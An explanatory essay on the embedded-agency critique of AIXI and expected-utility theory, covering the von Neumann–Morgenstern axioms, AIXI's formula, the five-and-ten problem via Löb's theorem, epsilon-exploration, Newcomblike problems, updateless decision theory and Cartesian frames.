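# Embedded Agency's Critique of AIXI and the Fate of the Expected-Utility Ideal

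## AIXI, expected utility and the agent inside its world

AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent that learns by trial and error. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, to describe what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in a world it knows nothing about. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest average reward, a calculation no computer can carry out.

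AIXI is a special case of the ideal agent in expected-utility theory, which is much older. The ideal agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. Most formal work on rational choice starts from this theory.

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, collects the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. A robot or a person is made of the same material as its surroundings and is much smaller than they are. AIXI is neither made of the same material as its world nor smaller than it. It interacts with its world only through fixed input and output channels, and nothing in the world can affect its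 internal workings. Researchers disagree about whether this criticism applies only to AIXI's picture of an agent or also to expected utility. Judging this requires knowing what each theory assumes.

### The theorem behind expected utility

Why should an ideal agent maximize an average, of all things? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

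- Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any third lottery N and any p above zero.

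If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when the expected value of u is higher under L. Conversely, any agent that maximizes the expected value of some u satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

A small case shows how the axioms produce the numbers. Take three outcomes: $100, $40 and nothing. Set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. By continuity there is some chance of winning $100 that the agent finds exactly as good as $40 in hand. Suppose that chance is 70%. Then u($40) = 0.7. Now offer the agent a choice:

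- Lottery L: $40 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing. Expected utility 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
- Lottery M: $100 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing. Expected utility 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.

The agent must prefer L, although M pays more on average ($50 against $32). The agent is indifferent between $40 and a 70% chance of $100, so by independence it can swap one for the other inside L without changing how much it values L. After the swap, L is a 56% chance of $100, which is better than M's 50% chance of the same prize.

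The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has u in its head or calculates anything; u is a summary of its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may take. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as part of the lotteries. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used a larger set of axioms to derive a subjective probability distribution along with the utility function. Theorists who want a different account of rational choice have to reject at least one axiom, and most of them reject independence.

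### How AIXI chooses

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models both the agent and its environment as Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. They take turns. In cycle k the agent writes an action a<sub>k</sub> on a shared tape. The environment reads it and writes back an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a reward r<sub>k</sub>, which is a number. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The exchange ends after cycle m, the agent's horizon. AIXI's choice in cycle k is then, in the notation of Demski and Garrabrant:

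$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program, treated as a hypothesis about how the world works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) is the output of q when the agent's actions are a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>. The last sum adds 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> for every program that responds to those actions with exactly the observations and rewards in question. Everything before cycle k has already happened, and AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when their output doesn't match that past.

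The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the horizon. Hutter uses chess to explain why the agent must consider this total and not just the next reward. If the only reward comes from winning, an agent that looks only one move ahead will play very badly.

Maxima and sums alternate in front of the bracket. Each sum over o and r averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum over a represents the agent's best choice. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before choosing the next, so its later choices may depend on what it has learned. The arg max at the far left returns the best action rather than its score.

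For example, suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI in effect assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The action "left" gives a reward of 1 in the first program's world and 0 in the second's, while "right" gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second.

With one cycle to go, left has an expected reward of 0.8 and right has 0.6, so AIXI goes left. (If the second world gave a reward of 5 for "right", AIXI would go right, even though it thinks that world is less likely.) With two cycles to go, the best plan fixed in advance is to go left twice, for an expected total of 1.6. AIXI can do better because the first reward reveals which world it is in. It goes left first and switches to right if it receives nothing, for an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The value of information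 follows from the order of the maxima and sums in AIXI's formula, so no separate exploration bonus is needed.

The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Feed a universal Turing machine with fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance of hitting on one particular program of ℓ bits is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and the chance that the output starts with a string x is the sum over all programs that print x first:

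$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This is the Solomonoff prior. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, and it favours short ones exponentially. Hutter's step from prediction to action was to let the programs take the agent's actions as input. (The weights can add up to slightly less than one, which Hutter regards as correctable.)

Solomonoff proved that if some computable distribution μ generates a string of zeros and ones, his prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities. If the shortest program for μ has K bits, the expected squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over all time, come to at most about 0.35 × K, plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the expected squared gaps must shrink towards zero.

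The result assumes that the true distribution is computable and therefore among the hypotheses, an assumption known as realizability. It also covers only predictions, and Hutter notes that good predictions do not guarantee good actions. He showed that no agent can approach the best possible average reward in every environment. For AIXI, he proved the weaker claim that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one.

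AIXI is an expected-utility maximizer. Hutter defines utility as the sum of future rewards and calls its expectation the value of a policy. In the terms of the theorem above, an outcome is a complete history of actions, observations and rewards; its utility is the total reward; and each policy is a lottery over histories, with probabilities from the Solomonoff prior. AIXI therefore satisfies the axioms by the easy direction of the theorem. Its utility function is defined by rewards that arrive through the input channel, not derived from its preferences. Hutter expected that humans would one day supply those rewards and use them to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

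### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain what AIXI leaves out with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic.

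Emmy is playing real life. She is somewhere inside the thing she is trying to improve, and she differs from Alexei in four ways. An embedded agent, by their definition,

- does not have well-defined input and output channels;
- is smaller than its environment;
- can reason about itself and improve itself;
- is made of parts similar to the environment.

Each item takes away something the AIXI formula needs. The expression U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) treats the actions as input from outside the program, free to vary while the program stays fixed. Emmy's action, however, is a fact about her world, and she will take only one. It is then so unclear what "the result of the other action" means for her that a simple formal agent that can prove things about its own code may take $5 when it could have had $10. The channels are also less clearly defined if the world contains a copy of Emmy, or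 a good enough prediction of her, because her decision then occurs in two places.

AIXI sums over programs that model every computable world in full detail. Emmy is too small to do this. She cannot store even one complete, accurate model of her world, because it would have to include her.

The other two properties have no counterpart in the formula. AIXI's policy is fixed, and its hypotheses describe everything except AIXI. Emmy can rewrite herself, and she needs some assurance that the rewritten Emmy will still want the same things. She is also made of parts, and a part she assigns to a subproblem may pursue an aim of its own. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four properties as separate, since Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts.

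Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is an idealization that nobody can build, like a frictionless plane, and say that their own sympathies lie with the theorist who studies an abstract model no one would ever run. They object only that this idealization leaves out part of what they want to understand. In their view, AIXI is informative about agents that approximately update over a hypothesis space that is approximately good enough, but an embedded agent has further problems that differ in kind. They use AIXI as a foil, but they also admire it, and would like to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei.

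Hutter does not dispute the diagnosis. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, and use the same comparison with a video game. But they think people had asserted AIXI's failures more often than they had proved them.

### How the idea developed

Hutter developed AIXI in a series of papers that led to a book in 2005. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) reported that computable approximations of AIXI had learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules beforehand. He also described AIXI as an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that the two interact, which is almost the opposite of the word's later sense.

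That later sense appeared the same year in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where Orseau and Ring (2012) objected that in all earlier work the agent computes outside its environment. They compared this to dualism in the philosophy of mind, and warned that an agent may take very large risks if it does not recognize that something could alter its memory or hardware.

They removed the separation in two steps. In the first, the agent's code and memory move into the environment, which can modify both, while an external device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. In the second, the environment runs the code as well. One of their illustrations is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple local rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, but once the grid begins to run, there need not be a boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid. Its utility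 is 1 for as long as a particular pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Patterns drifting in from outside can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart lasts longest on average.

Orseau and Ring gave up the dualistic agent but kept the maximization of expected utility. In their model, whoever writes the initial program does the maximizing and is the only one with a genuine choice. The program itself need not represent the utility function. Demski and Garrabrant see this as the approach's weak point. They object that it defines intelligence through a sort of super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside, while an embedded agent cannot step out of the universe to think about how to think.

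MIRI took up the subject soon afterwards. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) borrowed Orseau and Ring's phrase for the title of *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In December 2014, MIRI announced a research program with six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The program's main document, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (its title since 2016), lists four topics under the design of reliable agents: realistic world-models, decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection", the problem of trusting an agent smarter than oneself.

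*Embedded Agents*, published on 29 October 2018, introduced Alexei and Emmy and opened the series of illustrated posts by Demski and Garrabrant that became the 2019 paper. They describe the work as largely a rearrangement of the Soares and Fallenstein problems under four new headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The biggest change was in the motive. The earlier agenda listed things that would be useful to know for making AI safe, whereas Demski and Garrabrant present a single puzzle about how agency can exist inside a physical world at all.

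### Four parts and two uses of the premise

The expected-utility premise is that an ideal agent has one utility function and one probability distribution and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The premise has four parts, and a theory can drop one and keep the rest, though people often accept or reject it whole.

| Part | What it requires | Its place in the AIXI formula |
|---|---|---|
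| Utility | One function that scores complete outcomes | The reward total in the square bracket |
| Belief | One probability distribution, updated by Bayes' rule | The weights 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, and the removal of programs that do not fit the history |
| Result | A defined result for each available action, including those the agent will not take | U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>), with the actions as free input |
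| Maximization | Choice of the action with the highest score | The maxima and the arg max |

Bayes' rule, in the second row, is the standard way to revise probabilities on new evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each of AIXI's programs either matches the history or does not, so for AIXI the rule reduces to eliminating the programs that do not match and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

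The classical theorems justify only some of these parts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms yield a utility function whose expectation the agent should maximize, but they assume it already has probabilities. Savage's axioms yield the probabilities as well. Neither theorem supplies the result part, because both assume that each option comes with its consequences attached: a lottery is a list of prizes, and an act in Savage's theory is a table of what happens in each state of the world. An agent outside its world can take these options as given, but Emmy has to construct them. The embedded-agency critique therefore starts with something the theorems assume, and one can accept all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still not know what Emmy should do.

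The premise also has two uses. As a norm, it defines what choosing well means for an ideal agent, so an agent that departs from it is making a mistake. Hutter uses it in roughly this way when he writes that most if not all known facets of intelligence can be expressed as maximizing some utility function, and then looks for the agent that does so best. As a prediction, it is the claim that the sufficiently capable AIs people actually build will behave as though they were maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

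Neither use implies the other. The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, and whether a given system's preferences do so is a question of fact. In experiments such as the Allais paradox, many people choose between lotteries in a way that no utility function can reproduce. This counts against the axioms as a description of people, but many decision theorists still defend them as a norm. Conversely, training might produce AI systems that maximize expected utility even if that were not the right ideal for an embedded agent.

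Demski and Garrabrant are writing about the norm. AI risk is one of their main reasons for caring, but they say that in most cases they are not trying to link each puzzle to a specific way an AI system could fail. They do not picture a future machine that causes harm because it is "bad at counterfactuals". They worry that developers will be working with confused concepts of agency when they build very powerful systems, and they doubt that the confusion will clear up by itself as capabilities improve. They acknowledge in a footnote that evolution built human brains by brute-force search without understanding any of this.

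## Choosing an action when the choice is itself a fact about the world

Most formal theories of choice reduce to taking the action *a* with the largest f(*a*), where the function f scores each action. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most optimization is some variant of this. An agent needs f to choose this way. AIXI needs no extra machinery to obtain f, since it can run each of its hypotheses on "left" and on "right" and compare the outputs.

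Emmy has only the world she is in, and if she goes left, that world contains no record of what would have happened if she had gone right. To choose well, she needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if she took an action that she may not take. Much of the decision theory of embedded agents is a search for a sound way to produce such claims.

### Conditioning on what will not happen

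Probability theory seems to offer a way around the problem. Instead of feeding an action into the world, Emmy could work out how probable each outcome is given that she takes the action, and average the utilities with those probabilities:

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o),\qquad P(o\mid a)=\frac{P(o\ \&\ a)}{P(a)}$$

The definition fails for any action that Emmy is certain she won't take, because P(a) and P(o & a) are then both zero and the conditional probability is 0/0.

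This is hard to avoid. Standard Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If Emmy knows her own source code, and her action is whatever that code outputs, she gives that action probability one and every other action probability zero before comparing them. Dropping the assumption does not fully solve the problem, because a limited reasoner can also work out what it is going to do.

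If Emmy fills the gap with a number, the laws of probability allow any number there. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and has filled in $0 as the value of taking the $10 bill. She takes the $5 bill, as she expected, and so never sees anything that would correct the $0.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard test case has become the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version in which an agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, concludes that $5 must be the larger sum, and takes it. Even a competent program can make the same choice by valid logic.

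Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger, and Vladimir Slepnev then built a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. A malicious supplier can hand the agent a proof that is valid and still leads it to the worse action. The version that Demski and Garrabrant use needs no malicious supplier. It consists of an agent program A and a universe program U, each of which can refer to the other's code:

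```
A():
    search for proofs, up to some length limit, of sentences of the form
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",  x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent receives whichever amount it picks, $5 or $10. It takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 would pay more. If it searches long enough for such a proof, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 doesn't pay more.

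The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic, in which one can write sentences about what the system itself can prove. Let □P mean "P is provable". Anyone who trusts the system will accept "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that conditional only for sentences P that it can prove anyway:

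$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) traces the proof to a sentence Ψ that in some sense refers to itself, because it is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can verify that proof, so it also proves that Ψ is provable, and from the two together it derives P. So if Ψ is provable, P is provable too. If the system also proves □P → P, it follows, inside the system, that if Ψ is provable then P is true. This is what Ψ asserts, so the system has proved Ψ, and therefore P.

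For the two bills, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof within the agent's length limit.
2. The agent's search then finds a sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe also returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false. In logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false is true whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true as well.
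5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing except the code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can reproduce them. It proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(The search has a length limit, so the argument really needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Andrew Critch derived one in 2019 from assumptions about how efficiently the system can check its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of these with a weaker condition, under which checking a proof may take polynomially rather than linearly many steps.)

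Every step is valid, and everything the agent proves is true. Once it takes the $5, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true, so the agent can't decide which to act on by checking which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. For agents that don't rely on proofs, they speak of spurious counterfactuals, in which an action looks bad, so the agent avoids it, and avoiding it removes the evidence that it was good. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent fails precisely when it has enough time to find the proof.

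They admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $10 by default and a proof can only move it to $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof about both bills, shortest first, and take whichever bill pays more according to that proof. In the simple universe above, this agent takes the $10, since the non-spurious proof is very short. But one can rewrite the universe program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to analyze. The non-spurious proof then gets longer while the spurious one barely does, and eventually the agent finds the spurious one first.

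Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that only wants to reach a fixed level of utility needs a proof that its chosen action reaches it. Because the agent takes that action, the "if" part of the conditional is true, so the conditional cannot be vacuously true. A maximizer must also score the actions it rejects, and conditionals about those can be vacuously true. Real agents can rarely prove that an action is the best possible, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also arises for a more modest agent, which keeps a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action is better.

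### Uncertainty and forced exploration

The most common response is that no real agent is ever certain of its own action. It may know its code perfectly, but its hardware can fail. This small uncertainty keeps P(a) above zero, so it is possible to divide by P(a).

This often isn't enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the two-bill problem can still run through the spurious proof within that 95%. Even when an action's expected utility is well defined, it may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The expected utility of going right is then very low, because the agent would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If this is its whole reason for going left, its reasoning is flawed, because it has evaluated going right while broken and learned nothing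 about the path.

The thought experiment *Troll Bridge* presents the same worry as a proof. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its reasoning had broken down, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* reports a strong intuition that the agent could have crossed safely. It adds that an agent with somewhat looser logic may escape the argument, but only by luck.

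A more promising repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. If it plays similar games often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and learn from the result. Exploration works only if the agent cannot foresee it. Otherwise the agent could treat exploration as a separate case and never apply what it learns to ordinary choices. To keep exploration unpredictable, Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do.

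Slepnev had proposed something similar for proof-based agents under the name "playing chicken". Whenever such an agent can prove that it will not take an action, it takes that action. If its proof system proves only truths, the agent cannot prove that it will refuse the $10, because the proof would make it take the $10.

Exploration is risky because the agent must sometimes take actions that may be disastrous. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, as Demski and Garrabrant show with a job interview. An epsilon-explorer in a world of epsilon-explorers applies to be a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal even when theft would go unnoticed, and is either a superb judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code.

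Stealing may be very profitable as a random experiment. The interviewer can't predict it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, so the agent gets both the job and the goods. If the agent steals habitually, the interviewer predicts the theft and doesn't hire it. The agent's data come only from unpredictable thefts, so they accurately show that random stealing is profitable. But the agent needs to know what happens when it steals deliberately, which exploration by its nature can't sample.

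### Copies and predictors

The guard example goes wrong because the interviewer's model of the agent, which is part of the world, reflects what the agent is like. Philosophers know this kind of situation from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Demski and Garrabrant call a problem Newcomblike if the environment contains something that behaves like the agent, such as a copy, a similar agent or a good simulation.

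In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Emmy and her twin are robots with the same code and the same experiences. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. If Emmy holds her twin's choice fixed, defecting earns her an extra dollar either way. But the twin runs the same program, so they will make the same choice. The only possible results are $2 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better.

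Both calculations are correct, and they differ in what they count as the result of Emmy's action. Causal decision theory counts only the action's physical effects, so it holds the twin's choice fixed. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action as evidence, so it lets the twin's choice vary with hers. In the five-and-ten problem, Emmy had to separate only herself from the rest of the world. Here the world also contains her twin, and she has to decide whether to treat her choice as determining only her own action or the twin's as well.

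Exploration fails here too. Suppose both robots normally cooperate, and Emmy explores using private randomness. When she defects as an experiment, her twin still cooperates, so she earns $3 instead of $2. She and her twin both learn to defect, and each ends up with $1.

Löb's theorem, which made the agent with the two bills choose badly, can also lead programs to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. But if "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so the two programs cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates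 unconditionally, even though it could safely defect. A second program, PrudentBot, corrects this weakness. Self-fulfilling proofs can therefore be harmless or even useful, and it is hard to state a general rule that allows the proof about FairBot but excludes the one about the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control drops sharply as the copies become less similar to it. They don't know how to turn the idea into a calculation.

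Predictors that announce their predictions create a further difficulty. Suppose a predictor tells Emmy what she is about to do. If she would do the opposite of whatever she hears, an accurate predictor can't make the announcement. If she sometimes does as predicted, the predictor can steer her by choosing which of the self-fulfilling predictions to announce. However, Emmy can decide how she will respond to each announcement before any is made, and she can choose those responses in her own favour.

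### The card game and updateless decision theory

Fixing one's responses in advance can also help in a game without any announcement. Alice receives a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants *p* to be as low as possible. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. His best strategy is to be honest, because if he thinks the card is high with probability *q*, his expected loss *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² is smallest at *p* = *q*.

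They play once, and Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. Judged from where she now stands, she should show it. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she is someone who shows low cards, her refusal to show a card tells him that it is high. With two cards and two things to do with each, she has four policies:

| Alice's policy | Bob's *p*, low card | Bob's *p*, high card | Average loss |
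|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | 0 | 1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 50¢ |
| Never show | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25¢ |

Only the last policy hides Alice's card. Under it she loses 25 cents with either card, while under the others she loses nothing with a low card and a full dollar with a high one. Before the deal, she would gladly commit to hiding her card. Once she has seen that it is low, hiding it loses her 25 cents and would have helped her only if the card had been high.

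Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the rule of following the policy that looked best before any observation was made. A policy π assigns an action to each possible observation, and UDT selects

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_w P(w)\,u(w,\pi)$$

where w ranges over possible worlds, P(w) is the probability the agent gave to w at the outset, and u(w, π) is the utility of w if the agent follows π in it. The agent still looks at its card, but only to find out which line of the policy to carry out. It does not use the card to revise P and then choose afresh.

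In most problems this makes no difference. If the result of holding a low card depends only on what Alice does with a low card, the sum splits into one part for each observation, and the best policy is the best action for each observation. In the card game the sum doesn't split, because Bob's estimate in the low-card world depends on what Alice would have done with a high card. UDT keeps the secret and loses 25 cents. It also does well with copies and predictors. One policy governs both twins, so UDT cooperates. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the policy, so UDT takes one box.

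Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. An agent that has seen tails can only lose by paying, but UDT pays anyway. Many people find this hard to accept, and theorists disagree about whether UDT preserves expected utility at the level of policies or breaks with it by violating independence.

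UDT also leaves two of the difficulties unresolved. It requires a value of u(w, π) for every policy, including those the agent will not follow, so the problem of spurious proofs recurs, now about policies rather than actions. The agent that Slepnev tricked had a design similar to UDT.

The other difficulty is that UDT leaves every decision to an earlier self, which makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation. A Bayesian prior that already contains all possibilities satisfies this by assumption, but Emmy is smaller than her world and has to think of new possibilities over time. If Alice had never imagined a game in which hiding a low card protects a high one, her earlier self would have had no view about it and so no policy for her to follow. Much of what Emmy learns is also logical, such as the output of a long calculation. Nobody knows how to combine UDT with uncertainty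 about logical facts, a problem that Demski and Garrabrant list as logical updatelessness.

### The boundary as one of many

All these cases depend on where one draws the line between the agent and the rest of the world. Garrabrant made that line a mathematical object. He set out the theory in 2020, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which is motivated in part by the fixed agent and environment that *Embedded Agency* criticizes. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers.

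A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible states of the environment, and the dot is a function that maps an option and a state to a world in W. A frame looks like the matrix of an ordinary decision problem, with a row for each option and a column for each state. But many frames can describe the same worlds, and none has to be the true one.

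Newcomb's problem makes a good illustration. Here are two frames for it, with the payoff in dollars written in place of each world:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{box full} & \text{box empty}\\ \hline \text{take one} & 1{,}000{,}000 & 0\\ \text{take both} & 1{,}001{,}000 & 1{,}000 \end{array}\qquad\qquad \begin{array}{c|c} & \text{predictor is right}\\ \hline \text{take one} & 1{,}000{,}000\\ \text{take both} & 1{,}000 \end{array}$$

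In the left-hand frame, the prediction is part of the environment, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either column. In the right-hand frame, the choice also determines what is in the box, so taking one box is better. The theory allows both frames, which differ in what the agent controls. An agent can *ensure* a property if some row contains only worlds with that property, and *prevent* it if some row contains no such worlds. It *controls* the property if it can do both. The agent controls whether the box is full only in the right-hand frame.

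Observation has a similar definition. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. Someone who must decide about an umbrella before looking outside has two rows, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", while someone who can look first also has "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". The two definitions imply that no agent can both control and observe the same property, as long as there is at least one possible environment. If it could, it would have the option of making the property false whenever it was true. The same contradiction prevents an accurate predictor from announcing its prediction to someone determined to defy it.

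Garrabrant and colleagues also define an operation that moves the boundary by shifting some of the agent's choices into the environment. Applied to a team, it gives the view of a single member, who treats the teammates as part of the environment. Another operation deletes rows, which represents an agent that has committed not to use certain options, as Alice would like to do before the deal. In both cases the new agent is a "subagent" of the old one, so the same formal relation covers a member of a team and a person bound by an earlier promise. AIXI's formalism cannot represent agents that overlap in this way.

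With Cartesian frames, Emmy no longer has to assume that one boundary is built into the world. But a frame is still a function from options and states to worlds, so its matrix must already have entries for the row she won't choose. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes an agent's ability to choose freely as basic and states that it does not attempt to describe what the agent should do. In 2021 Garrabrant and colleagues still listed probability over environments as future work, so the framework could not yet express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility. In later work on finite factored sets, Garrabrant looked for a way to model such dependencies without building in agency or belief, as he discussed on the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

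### Whether correct counterfactuals exist

If several frames are equally legitimate, perhaps there is no fact about what would have happened had Emmy taken the other bill. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection against themselves. Someone outside the universe can easily say that the agent should take the $10, because they have already described the universe with the agent left out and can compare how different agents would do in it. Separating the agent from the rest of the universe in this way is most of the problem. An agent inside the universe can't observe how the world depends on its choice, so counterfactuals may be something agents invent.

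Demski and Garrabrant accept that they may be fooling themselves, but don't think this removes the mystery, because whatever intelligent agents do when they make decisions, it works. If a person about to take $10 is asked what would happen if she took $5 instead, she may give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. She still sees that $5 is worse and takes the $10. A formal agent can hold equally absurd beliefs about the $10, take the $5, and be unable to escape the error. This shows that there is something left to explain, but not that each choice has one correct counterfactual. A theory might need only a method of inventing counterfactuals that reliably leads agents to take the larger amount.

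A commenter on the post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that spurious proofs arise only because researchers used the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, so that they could reuse existing proof methods, and that the substitute's limits should surprise nobody. This is right about step 4 of the proof, where a false "if" part makes the whole conditional true. But it doesn't explain the counterfactual "if", and the usual accounts are of little use. Philosophers typically explain "if she had gone right" by looking at possible worlds in which she goes right. Emmy's choice is the output of a fixed program, so when "A() = 10" is false, it is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is, and holds in no possible world.

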